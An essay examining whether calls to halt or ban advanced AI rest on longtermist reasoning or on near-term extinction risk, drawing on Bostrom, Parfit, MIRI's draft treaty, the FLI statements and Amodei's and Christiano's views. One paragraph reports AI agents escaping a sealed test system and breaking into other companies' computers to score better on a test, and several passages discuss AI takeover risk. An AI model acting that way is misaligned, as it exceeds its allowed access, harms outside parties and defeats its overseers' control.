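# Do calls for drastic AI measures rest on longtermism or on near-term extinction risk?

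## Why extinction would be bad, and which measures are in dispute

Some researchers, writers and campaigners want governments to stop the development of more capable artificial intelligence (AI), for decades if necessary, under a treaty that states would enforce by military means as a last resort. They could justify this demand on either of two different grounds, that AI might soon kill everyone now alive or that human extinction might prevent an enormous number of future people from existing.

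The longtermist and near-term arguments for drastic measures both start from the fear that AI could kill everyone. Several companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task, and nobody yet knows how to make sure that such a system would pursue the goals its makers intended. A superintelligence with other goals could kill us on purpose or as a side effect. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that this would almost certainly happen. Other people who want a halt put the probability far lower. Critics often attribute calls for a halt to longtermism, while many advocates say they are worried about near-term extinction and expect to die in it themselves.

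### Longtermism and existential risk

The philosopher William MacAskill proposed the word "longtermism" in 2017 and has reworded its definition several times. In 2022, he preferred to define it as the view that we ought to treat the protection of future generations' interests as "a key moral priority of our time". He gave this wording in a reply to Scott Alexander's post *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022) on the effective altruism movement's forum. Strong longtermism is the view that protecting those interests is *the* key moral priority of our time.

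A longtermist can think people in the far future important without ranking them above everything else, just as an environmentalist can with nature. Strong longtermists go further. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2021) defines their view as the claim that effects on the far future matter more than anything else in determining how good our options are or, in a second version, what we ought to do. In public, MacAskill prefers to promote the weaker claim, because he is more confident of it and thinks that in today's world the two recommend the same actions most of the time.

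MacAskill coined the term "longtermism" partly because "people interested in reducing existential risk" described a different group. Someone can work to prevent extinction without any special concern for the far future, if she thinks that the danger is high this century and that we can do something about it. Advocates of a halt now make the same point to their critics.

Existential risk is also wider than extinction risk, the probability that everyone dies. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Nick Bostrom (2013) counts as existential any threat of premature extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Extinction is one of his four classes. In the other three, humanity survives, at least for a time, but never comes close to the highest level of technology it could have reached, reaches it in an irreparably bad way, or reaches it in a good state and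 then ruins its prospects. The definition needs the word "premature" because, as Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the physics of the universe will eventually end humanity anyway, so the catastrophe would be an early end.

Extinction in the next few decades would kill the people now alive, whereas permanent stagnation would deprive later generations of what they might have become, and people now alive might hardly notice it. The term "existential risk" covers both, so a speaker who uses it may be thinking only of her own death or may also be counting the far future, and listeners often can't tell which. "Near-term extinction risk" is a narrower term for the probability that everyone dies within the lifetime of people now living, and using it doesn't commit anyone to a view about the far future.

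Bostrom quotes a thought experiment that the philosopher Derek Parfit published in 1984. It compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater. If we count only the dead, most people are plainly right, because with eight billion alive, the first war kills about 7.9 billion and the second only 80 million more. Parfit's ranking makes sense only if we also count the history that would follow from the first war's survivors, which he thought was nearly all of civilised history.

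On what philosophers call an impersonal view, possible future people count too, so it is a loss if they never exist. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is so for particular people. Here those are the people who already exist, so the absence of later generations does not count as a loss. An argument for a halt is a case from present lives if it counts only the deaths and losses of people now alive, and a case from the long-term future if it counts the value of everyone who could live later.

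### Astronomical waste

Longtermists often cite a calculation from Bostrom (2003). *Astronomical Waste* first estimates the loss from delaying space settlement, and only later turns to extinction risk. An advanced civilisation could use the energy of stars to support people, and Bostrom takes the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, to hold about 10¹³ stars. He estimates that, with technology engineers had at least outlined, one star could power 10⁴² computing operations a second, while a human brain needs perhaps 10¹⁷. The supercluster could then run 10³⁸ simulated minds at once. If each mind lives for a century, delaying settlement by a century means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or about 10²⁹ for every second of delay. Readers who doubt that a simulated mind is a person can use his lower estimate, which assumes ten billion biological humans around each star and still gives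 a loss of more than ten trillion lives a second.

Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk matters far more than haste, though he acknowledges that this loss seems to favor haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a year's delay loses roughly a billionth of the potential value, or less, while an extra percentage point of existential risk loses a hundredth of it in expectation. A utilitarian who wants to maximize total happiness should therefore accept a delay of more than ten million years to cut the risk by one point, and should treat reducing existential risk as "priority number one, two, three and four".

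A thirty-year halt seems negligible next to ten million years. But the ten-million-year figure assumes that future lives would be worth living, that their value adds up, that it doesn't shrink much with distance in time, and that it is a loss if possible people never exist. Bostrom shows that the result still holds if the second and third assumptions are relaxed slightly. It doesn't hold without the last one, and he discusses what follows in that case.

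On a person-affecting view, our obligations are to actual people and not to merely possible ones, so the harm of extinction in 2003 would have been the loss of about 40 years from each of six billion lives. Bostrom calls this a large disaster, but one in the same "big ballpark" as poverty, hunger and disease, so someone who held this view should treat existential risk as very important without letting it override every other concern. He adds that some people now alive might live long enough to enjoy the future if medicine learned to stop ageing, and he thinks it overconfident to put the chance of that below about 1 per cent. Even a 1 per cent chance of billions of years of excellent life is worth a great deal, but people have to survive until ageing can be stopped. The person-affecting utilitarian therefore has to weigh the risk of catastrophe against the certainty that people are dying of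 old age in the meantime, and this "should lead her to emphasize speed".

Retellings of the paper tend to leave this part out. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry on *astronomical waste*, writers who use the phrase to support longtermism typically mean the loss from never expanding into space, whereas Bostrom's subject was the loss from expanding late. The omission matters to the dispute over halting AI because it hides how patient longtermists can be. By their own values, they could wait centuries and lose almost nothing. A sixty-year-old who counts only living people and thinks superintelligence might cure ageing can't wait that long. Someone who expects no such cure would lose only AI's more ordinary benefits by waiting, so most of the reason to hurry disappears. Bostrom later worked out the sums for existing people in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026).

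### Reasons between the living and the unborn

Bostrom's two kinds of utilitarian hold very different views, and most people's views fall somewhere between them. Andreas Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die even if humanity lasts, many of them horribly and too soon. The puzzle is why it should matter so much that others will survive them.

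One reason extinction would be bad doesn't depend on any philosophy of the far future. If AI killed everyone twenty years from now, the victims would include some two billion children who have not yet been conceived. A strict person-affecting view leaves them out. As Bostrom explains in a footnote, almost anything we do on a large scale changes who meets whom and when, and therefore which children are conceived, so we can rarely say that our choice made things worse for a particular child. Few people will find that a good reason to ignore a ten-year-old's death in 2046. Someone can count her death without counting the children who would have been born after the catastrophe, because she would have lived and they would never exist.

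The philosopher Samuel Scheffler, in *The Importance of the Afterlife. Seriously*, gives another answer, based on what the living care about. By "afterlife" he means the survival of other people after one's own death. Suppose you knew that you would live a long life and die in your sleep, but that an asteroid would destroy the Earth thirty days later. Scheffler thinks that a cancer researcher, a composer or an engineer who makes bridges safe from earthquakes would then see much less point in carrying on. Since this might just be worry about one's children and friends, he also considers P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humanity has become infertile but nobody dies early. Scheffler argues that people would still despair, and that only the absence of future generations could explain it. He concludes that our reasons to prevent extinction don't all derive from duties to our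 descendants, because we need future people in order to lead good lives ourselves.

The argument only partly fits the AI case. The people in Scheffler's scenario live for years knowing that the end is near, whereas a superintelligence might kill everyone within hours, before anyone had time to lose heart. But sudden extinction would also ruin the projects people have devoted their lives to, because nobody would be left to finish or use them. People alive today can care about that loss apart from their own deaths.

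Johann Frick, another philosopher, thinks that humanity has value in itself, like a great work of art or a wonder of nature, and that this gives us a reason to preserve it. Mogensen places this among views on which what matters is conserving valuable things that already exist, whereas for Parfit and Bostrom it matters that there be more flourishing lives. Similarly, someone who would grieve at the loss of the last tiger isn't adding up the happiness of future tigers. Impartial reasons like these may not always favour survival, though. Toby Handfield argues that the strongest reasons for prolonging the species are partial ones, which come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations, and that impartial reasons will probably end up favouring extinction.

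Neither Scheffler nor Frick puts a figure on the loss, so their reasons are hard to weigh against the known benefits that a halt would postpone. The final answer, which counts all possible people, does supply figures. Bostrom estimates 10¹⁶ future lives even if humanity never leaves the Earth. A cut in existential risk of one millionth of a percentage point is then worth a hundred million lives. If we count only the eight billion people now alive, the same cut is worth eighty lives.

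Only this last way of counting requires longtermism. The others give a person reasons to fear extinction that go beyond her own death, sometimes far beyond it, even if she thinks she has no obligation to consider the interests of people in the year 30,000.

### What people propose to do

The proposals run from mild to severe:

1. More spending on safety. Governments and companies put more money into testing AI systems and into research on how to control them, and development carries on.
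2. A short pause. Developers stop, or wait before a particular step, for weeks or months.
3. A halt of decades. Nobody trains more capable systems until safety research has caught up, however long that takes.
4. A ban that states enforce at the risk of war.

Hardly anyone objects in principle to the first. The second now has support from inside the industry. Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of disaster from AI is not fixed but depends on how people build it. Michael Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Amodei wants a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, to help build the next. Anthropic has started with a 14-day wait of its own and has put off training its next model by at least six weeks.

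MIRI's proposal is at the other end. Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, draft a treaty that the United States and China would sign first and other countries would join. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the signatories would forbid any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. By 2025, developers had trained about thirty models with more than ten times that amount. Owners of more than sixteen top-end AI chips, or the equivalent (about $500,000 worth in 2025), would have to move them to sites that inspectors monitor. Governments would also restrict research into better training methods and more efficient chips, because such advances would eventually make the limits on computing power useless.

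The signatories could respond to a country or company that tried to build superintelligence anyway with trade restrictions, asset freezes and visa bans and, if those failed, targeted cyber or military attacks on the facilities. Under MIRI's conditions, states must exhaust the alternatives first except in an emergency, explain themselves in public, keep the damage to others small and stop when the forbidden work stops. MIRI also argues that states which understood the danger might attack one another even without a treaty, and that agreed inspections would make this less likely. Still, a strike on a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could start a war, even if the treaty requires strikes to be proportionate.

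The list does not separate how long a stop lasts from how hard states enforce it. These can vary independently, since even a two-year halt could lead to war, while states could keep to a thirty-year halt by consent. A long stop postpones whatever good AI would have done for people alive today, and enforcement may get some of them killed.

Both sides miss the difference between a very long halt and a permanent one. Scher and colleagues want their halt to last until AI development can go ahead without the risks, rather than until a set date. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise propose a treaty of unlimited duration but seem, as Bostrom remarks, to favour building superintelligence eventually. A longtermist like Bostrom would have cause for alarm if the world gave up the technology for good, because his examples of permanent stagnation, one of the four classes of existential catastrophe, include a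 stable global regime that blocks further technological change. On his reasoning, the world should be willing to wait a very long time but should never give up the technology. For someone who counts only people now alive, a halt of 150 years is no different from a permanent one.

### What it means for a demand to rest on longtermism

When critics say that the call for a ban rests on longtermism, they may mean that advocates give longtermism as their reason, which can be checked against what advocates publish. Yudkowsky and Soares's model treaty, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, opens with its signatories' alarm at the prospect of "the deaths of all people and the end to all human endeavor". The second phrase could be read as a longtermist concern, but the first is about people dying.

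She may mean instead that longtermism motivates the advocates, whatever they say in public. This is harder to check, and people's motives can differ from their public arguments without anybody lying. Alexander thinks that philosophers whose real motive is longtermism should say so. With everyone else, he prefers to start with the risk that you and everyone you know will die, because listeners can then take the problem seriously without first accepting a disputed theory about the far future. MacAskill replied that he gets nervous about promoting anything other than what one fundamentally believes, because people who join a cause for its means rather than its ends may leave when the facts change. He warned that some people who learn how much superintelligence could do for their own generation may decide that the risk is small by comparison and want to speed up its development.

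Or she may mean that the argument fails without longtermism as a premise. Neither the advocates' speeches nor their private convictions can settle that. We have to remove the premise and see whether the conclusion still follows. A committed longtermist can give a finance minister a good argument based on present lives, and the minister need not care about the longtermist's reasons for writing it.

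Two reasons can each be enough to justify one measure, while the case for a more drastic measure may depend on only one of them. Suppose a town closes an old bridge that might collapse under the cars that cross it today, and that is also the last of its kind, so people in later centuries would miss it. Either reason alone would justify the closure, whichever one the mayor mentioned or was moved by. But suppose the town then proposes to close every road within ten miles for thirty years to protect the bridge from vibration. The safety of the drivers can't justify that, since they could simply stay off the bridge, so the case depends on how much we think we owe to people who will want to look at it in 2400.

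Alexander constructed an example in which it matters whether you count future people. You can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or have a 1 per cent chance of preventing a war that would kill all ten billion people on Earth. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, both options are worth a hundred million lives, so someone who counts only living people has no reason to prefer either. A longtermist would choose the chance of preventing the war without hesitation. Alexander admits that he had to rig the example to produce a disagreement, and he doubts that real choices often look like it. But he was thinking of charitable projects, and a halt of several decades would burden living people far more than a donation does.

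## The reasons given in the public calls

Between March 2023 and November 2026, advocates of a halt and their more moderate allies published letters, statements, essays and lectures, which we can read to see whether the advocates argue from longtermism in public. Most are short and addressed to people with no interest in moral philosophy.

### Two calls in March 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the first call to become famous, the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It drew more than 31,000 signatures. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories wouldn't agree quickly. Within days the institute explained, in its *FAQs about FLI’s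 Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), that it didn't want to stop all AI research or the use of products already on the market.

The signatories give their reasons as four questions. They ask whether machines should be free to swamp the public with propaganda, whether we want to hand over every job, "including the fulfilling ones", whether to build nonhuman minds that could one day outnumber and replace us, and whether to risk losing control of our civilisation. The signatories don't describe anyone dying. The last two questions come close to existential risk, since a civilisation that had lost control for good would have lost much of its potential. But the good future they describe is a near-term one, a "long AI summer" in which "we reap the rewards" and society gets time to adapt. People with quite different fears could sign the letter, and its first footnote cites both Bostrom's book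 *Superintelligence* and *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others on the harms of existing language models.

Yudkowsky refused to sign the letter. In TIME on 29 March, he wrote that it understated the danger and asked for too little. He expects that if anyone builds a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like present conditions, "literally everyone on Earth will die", and he calls this the obvious outcome rather than a remote possibility. Researchers needed more than sixty years to get from the first idea of artificial intelligence to the systems of 2023. He thinks making a superhuman system safe, meaning only that it doesn't kill everyone, could take at least half as long, so a six-month pause would be too short.

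So he proposed an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exemption for governments or armies. States would close the large computing clusters, cap the computing power anyone could use for training, and lower the cap as methods improved. They would also track every graphics processor sold. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted governments to say explicitly that they rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear powers would run some risk of such an exchange to make large training runs less likely.

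Some readers took this for a call to drop nuclear bombs on countries that wouldn't sign. Two days later, Yudkowsky replied that he had meant conventional airstrikes, even against a country that threatened to answer with nuclear weapons, and that he saw no reason to give up the taboo on using such weapons first. He conceded that attacking a state that had never signed the treaty would be extraordinary, though he pointed to Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor. He had been blunt on purpose because he thinks anyone who proposes a treaty owes readers an honest account of how it would be enforced, including through sanctions that starve families and wars that kill people.

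Eliezer Yudkowsky's TIME article appeals to the danger to children alive today and does not mention descendants or galaxies. His partner had written to him that Nina, a young girl, lost a tooth on the same day that GPT-4's exam results came out. He describes the grief of seeing a daughter lose a tooth and thinking "she's not going to get a chance to grow up". If states did what he asks, he writes, there would be a chance "that maybe Nina will live". He thinks policymakers will agree to such large measures only if they realise that their own children will otherwise die too.

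The length of his moratorium fits this reason better than one might expect. A child who lost a first tooth in 2023 would be in her mid-thirties when a thirty-year halt ended. Even if superintelligence killed her then, she would have had decades that Yudkowsky thinks she is otherwise about to lose. Nor does anyone need to count the unborn to rank extinction above nuclear war, because a war that leaves survivors kills fewer of the living. Whether to *risk* a war is harder, since it depends on how likely each disaster is, and Yudkowsky's probability for AI is close to certainty. (Critics make much of a remark of his elsewhere about the survivors of such a war.)

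### One sentence about extinction

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023. The signatories want the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war", but they don't ask anyone to stop developing AI. The centre's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) describes them as a coalition that includes AI scientists, philosophers, legal scholars and pandemic scientists. Several signatories are scientists at Chinese institutions, including Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, so it is hard to argue that fear of extinction from AI comes only from a Western philosophical movement. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, and their companies continued to develop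 AI.

The sentence doesn't state why extinction would be bad. Its comparisons to pandemics and nuclear war suggest that the concern is the people who would die, since that is mainly why governments guard against both. But a longtermist could also sign without hesitation, because "extinction" covers both the deaths and the loss of everything that would have happened afterwards. The list of signatories shows that a person can publicly fear extinction without wanting a halt. To demand one, they would also have to believe that the danger is high and that milder measures wouldn't reduce it enough.

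### The book and the treaties

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) expands the claim of the TIME article into a book. According to the publisher's description, the companies have a good chance of building superintelligence on a timescale of "years or decades".

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), a paper that lays out the book's argument claim by claim, finds that the step from that danger to a worldwide ban by treaty needs two further claims, that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe and that states must enact it now. It finds that the book argues for these "far less fully". If the case for a ban relies on an unstated concern for future people, it probably does so in these two claims. The claim that superintelligence would kill everyone is a prediction,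 and its truth doesn't depend on anyone's moral views. But calling a treaty the best response requires judging that its benefits justify its drawbacks, which depends partly on whose losses count.

Yudkowsky and Soares's draft treaty, on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, defines superintelligence as any AI capable enough to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". It allows only member states to own or operate AI chips whose unsupervised use could lead to superintelligence, "for the safety of the Parties and of all life on Earth". In a note, the drafters compare a non-signatory's creation of one superintelligence to a mass thermonuclear exchange. They also advise against smaller first steps that would merely keep a shutdown possible, because they doubt that the situation will become much clearer before it is too late.

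The preamble does not mention future generations, although treaties routinely do. The Charter of the United Nations opens with the wish to save "succeeding generations" from war, and the 1992 climate convention refers to present and future generations. Yudkowsky and Soares could have used similar language without it seeming unusual, but they wrote instead of "the deaths of all people" and "the end to all human endeavor".

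In the longer report from their institute, Scher and colleagues begin with dangers that arise when people use AI as a tool: automation that destabilises economies, weapons that tempt states to strike first, engineered diseases, and surveillance that lets a few people hold extreme power. They think "humanity can probably survive them". Their main reason for a halt of "potentially decades" is the danger of an AI takeover, which they regard as greater and more irreversible and which would plausibly end in extinction. They add that the halt would help against unemployment, misuse and war, so people who aren't worried about takeover might support it too.

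When Scher and colleagues explain why even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable, they appeal to the number of deaths. Societies already take strict precautions, in the nuclear industry for example, against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. Eight billion divided by one or two million is several thousand, the death toll of a very bad industrial accident, so the comparison works with the present population alone. If they had counted possible future people, the ratio would have been astronomically larger. Longtermism could be the reason for ranking catastrophes as worse when humanity can't recover from them, because of everything a recovered humanity would go on to do, but the argument from deaths doesn't rely on it.

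Another argument appeals to national self-interest. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, argues for a ban by treaty because no country gains from AI that could wipe out humanity. A government could accept this argument while caring only about its own citizens.

### A prohibition with many reasons

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, calls for governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will keep it safe and under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". By 2026, the institute counted more than 134,000 signatories.

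A short introduction to the statement lists the concerns behind it, starting with economic obsolescence and disempowerment, followed by losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control, then risks to national security, and finally "even potential" extinction. Signatories gave equally varied reasons for the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin 2026). The actor Stephen Fry objects to a power that we could neither understand nor control. Another actor, Joseph Gordon-Levitt, doesn't want AI that imitates humans and grooms children to sell advertisements. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, fears for "the very foundations of our common humanity". Of the well-known AI researchers, Stuart Russell mentions extinction, but he regards the proposal as a demand for adequate safety measures, not "a ban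 or even a moratorium in the usual sense".

Most of these losses would fall on living people without killing them, so they don't fit neatly under either longtermism or near-term extinction risk. Critics and advocates both tend to forget them when they argue about which is the real reason. These losses also support milder measures, since a worker who fears for her job might be content with taxes, retraining or a slower rollout, and would probably not want a data centre bombed to protect it.

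The statement's condition about public buy-in expresses a view about who should get to decide, which people can hold however likely they think extinction is. Under that condition, the prohibition would stand even if scientists agreed that superintelligence would be safe, as long as most people still didn't want it. Fear of extinction can't explain keeping it then, because the danger would be gone. Concern for the far future can't either, and a longtermist might object to the condition, since a public that never changed its mind would shut the technology out for good.

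### Slowing down without stopping

By the summer of 2026, many people inside the AI companies wanted the option to slow down. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had escaped a sealed test system, reached the internet and broken into the computers of at least two other companies to score better on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said that the incident had forced the company to pause its model training and that the industry might have to pace development.

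A week after that disclosure, 1,171 employees of the leading companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the head of Anthropic, published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. This is milder than a pause, since they want tools to slow AI down if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Their shared concern is that capabilities may advance faster than our ability to understand or control the systems. The joint text does not mention deaths, but some signatories went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race", while a signatory at Anthropic worried about liberty and prosperity.

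Anthropic had sounded bolder in June. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) describes a company blog post that favoured a globally coordinated agreement to pause AI development temporarily, or at least slow it down, before AI systems can improve themselves without human oversight. In September, Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and by November he was calling a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

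Amodei's reasons in that November essay are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. He and Yudkowsky therefore disagree mostly about facts. Yudkowsky thinks nobody can make superintelligence safe with anything like present methods, while Amodei thinks the right choices could make the risks very small. Neither needs to appeal to future generations to make his case.

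The dangers Amodei describes are also near-term. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the entire internet and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones, but he now thinks even one or two extra years of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. He weighs this against the value of faster medical progress, citing his father, who died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and his own early-stage cancer, which they couldn't have treated fifty years ago. Yudkowsky appeals to a particular child to argue for a halt, while Amodei appeals to particular patients to argue for continuing carefully.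 Someone who counts only people alive today still has to take both appeals seriously.

Paul Christiano, a researcher who had just joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, was gloomier when he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that month. *Driverless* (Wells 2026) quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems with their own goals would be in control, and that even the president of the United States couldn't stop them. If development continues as fast as possible, he thinks the odds are "something like a coin flip". He told his listeners that for most of them "the most likely reason they will die is because of an AI accident".

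Christiano's estimates for the coming year are lower but still high. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) gives one in its headline. In an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gives a one in three chance that within a year somebody could have a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government. He wants the companies to stop work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Without such security, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence midway, and the companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their systems going wrong. Companies might meet his security condition for resuming work long before anyone solved the whole problem of controlling superintelligence.

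Christiano thinks many people would die in a takeover or soon after it, but that it would be terrible even if we lived, because it would be, he said, "the end of human sovereignty and self-determination". A permanent takeover that humanity survived would count as an existential catastrophe but not an extinction. It would also harm people now alive, who would have to live under it, so one can dread it for their sake without considering later generations.

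### The calls side by side

The table sets out what each call asks for, the losses it concerns, and the passage that comes nearest to the long-term future.

| Call | Measure | Deaths and losses | Time scale | Nearest to the long-term future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, pause letter, March 2023 | Pause of at least six months in training systems beyond GPT-4 | Propaganda, jobs, replacement by machines, loss of control; no deaths | No date; pause at once | "Flourishing future" that we ourselves enjoy |
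| Yudkowsky in TIME, March 2023 | Indefinite worldwide moratorium, with airstrikes if necessary | Everyone on Earth, children included | Death soon after anyone builds it; safety may take thirty years or more | Danger to all life on Earth; no future generations |
| Center for AI Safety, May 2023 | Global priority; no halt | Extinction | None | The word "extinction" |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, draft treaty, 2025 | Ban of unlimited duration | All people, all life on Earth | Years or decades | "The end to all human endeavor" |
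| Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | Halt of potentially decades | Extinction first; also war, jobs, misuse, tyranny | Perhaps a few years | Takeover as irreversible |
| Future of Life Institute, superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Prohibition until science and public agree | Work, freedom, dignity, control, security, possibly extinction | Companies aim for the coming decade | "Potential human extinction" |
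| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Tools for slowing down | Loss of understanding and control; no deaths | Automated AI research could be close | "A dramatically better future" |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Legal limits on speed; no general pause | Loss of control, cyberattacks, biological weapons | Now | Great benefits in medicine, science and poverty reduction |
| Christiano, as Wells quotes him, November 2026 | Stop to work on algorithms until it is secure | Many deaths, end of self-determination | Three years, possibly less than one | "End of human sovereignty" |

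None of these passages argues from the number of people who might live in the future. The two most drastic calls, the TIME article and the draft treaty, come closest to citing only the risk that everyone will die. Jobs and dignity appear in the milder or more conditional demands, which need support from people who disagree about much else. We should expect roughly this pattern if the advocates of drastic measures believe what they write, since few losses other than everyone's death would seem large enough to justify their proposals.

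### Where humanity's future does appear

Some evidence points the other way, and most of it concerns ending the halt rather than starting it. Bostrom remarked that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want somebody to build superintelligence eventually. In the TIME article, Yudkowsky writes that people could in principle survive creating something much smarter than themselves, given precision, preparation and new scientific insight.

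If the wait lasts longer than thirty years, many people alive today will die before it ends. Anyone who wants humanity to have superintelligence in 2090, for example, seems to want it largely for others. This suggests concern for more than the present population. But most people hope that things will go well after their own deaths without believing that the interests of future generations are a key moral priority. And the wish to build superintelligence one day is a reason to lift the halt once the danger has passed, not a reason to impose it. Even without that wish, someone who expected to die from AI in the next decade would have just as much reason to want a halt.

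The phrase "all human endeavor" is slightly stronger evidence of longtermism, since it names a loss beyond the deaths. But it fits longtermism no better than it fits Scheffler's idea that people alive today need others to carry on their projects. In the TIME article, Yudkowsky also raises two concerns that extend beyond living human beings. He regrets that a superintelligence wouldn't care for "sentient life in general", and he says developers might create conscious digital minds with rights. However, he presents the concern about digital minds as an aside and explains that the danger doesn't depend on it.

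In February 2024, the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for an AI pause, published an open letter with the Elders, a group of former statesmen. It asked world leaders for "long-view leadership" on the climate crisis, pandemics, nuclear weapons and ungoverned AI. Although the institute put a long view in that letter's title, it didn't use one to argue for a prohibition of superintelligence.

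Amodei, who opposes a halt, uses the grandest language about the species. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei 2026) compares humanity's situation to that of a young civilisation that has to survive its own technology, and describes a coming rite of passage that "will test who we are as a species". It also criticises people who call for "extreme actions" without the evidence to justify them. If talk of humanity's destiny were the mark of longtermism, Amodei would count as a longtermist before Yudkowsky, even though Amodei wants to keep building AI.

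### Stated reasons and motives

Reading the public calls can establish only the reasons people gave, not whether those were their real motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), a critic of the technology industry, points out that Anthropic was winning the race among AI companies and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing everyone down. Karpf is willing to suppose that Amodei's concern is genuine but still doesn't want him to set the pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Amodei has to believe careful management can make the risks acceptable, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of building the technology in order to improve it. Neither suspicion involves longtermism, and commercial interest is at least as plausible a hidden motive in this field.

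The thousand people who sign a statement may have different motives, and wording short enough for all of them to accept doesn't show where they differ. The Center for AI Safety's sentence is the extreme case, because a longtermist, a pacifist and the head of an AI company could each sign it for reasons that the others reject.

Yudkowsky's silence about future generations in his magazine article is slightly better evidence of his reasons than the same silence in a committee's press release. Someone who holds back an unpopular premise to win over the public would presumably hold back unpopular conclusions too, but Yudkowsky wrote about bombing data centres in a mass-market magazine and added that he didn't expect governments to act on it. His silence isn't proof, because he could be candid about what his treaty would require and still choose the reason for it that he thought readers would share.

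A writer who doesn't mention the long-term future may not hold longtermist views, may hold them but think the argument doesn't need them, or may hold them but think they would put people off. A letter to the general public looks the same in each case. Advocates have less reason to leave such views out when they argue with one another about which reasons to give.

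## What advocates say to one another about their reasons

AI risk researchers and their funders argue on the Effective Altruism Forum, the main discussion board of a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. In 2022 they began to ask whether they should stop introducing AI risk through longtermism. Hardly anyone was campaigning for a long halt to AI development yet, so they were mostly discussing how to recruit researchers and donors. The forum is public, but most regular readers knew longtermism well and many believed in it, so a writer had little reason to hide the same belief.

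### Why start with extinction?

In *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"*, Neel Nanda (2022) argued that newcomers have reason enough to work on extinction risk if they accept either of two claims, and needn't first settle how much people in the distant future matter. One claim is that AI has at least a 1 per cent chance of causing human extinction within Nanda's lifetime. The other is that biological threats such as an engineered pandemic have at least a 0.1 per cent chance. His own estimate for AI was 10 to 20 per cent. Nanda, who had just joined Anthropic, doubted that morality is about maximising total happiness, gave some priority to people alive today and did "not really identify as a longtermist". He thought his disagreement with others in the movement had almost no effect on what he did.

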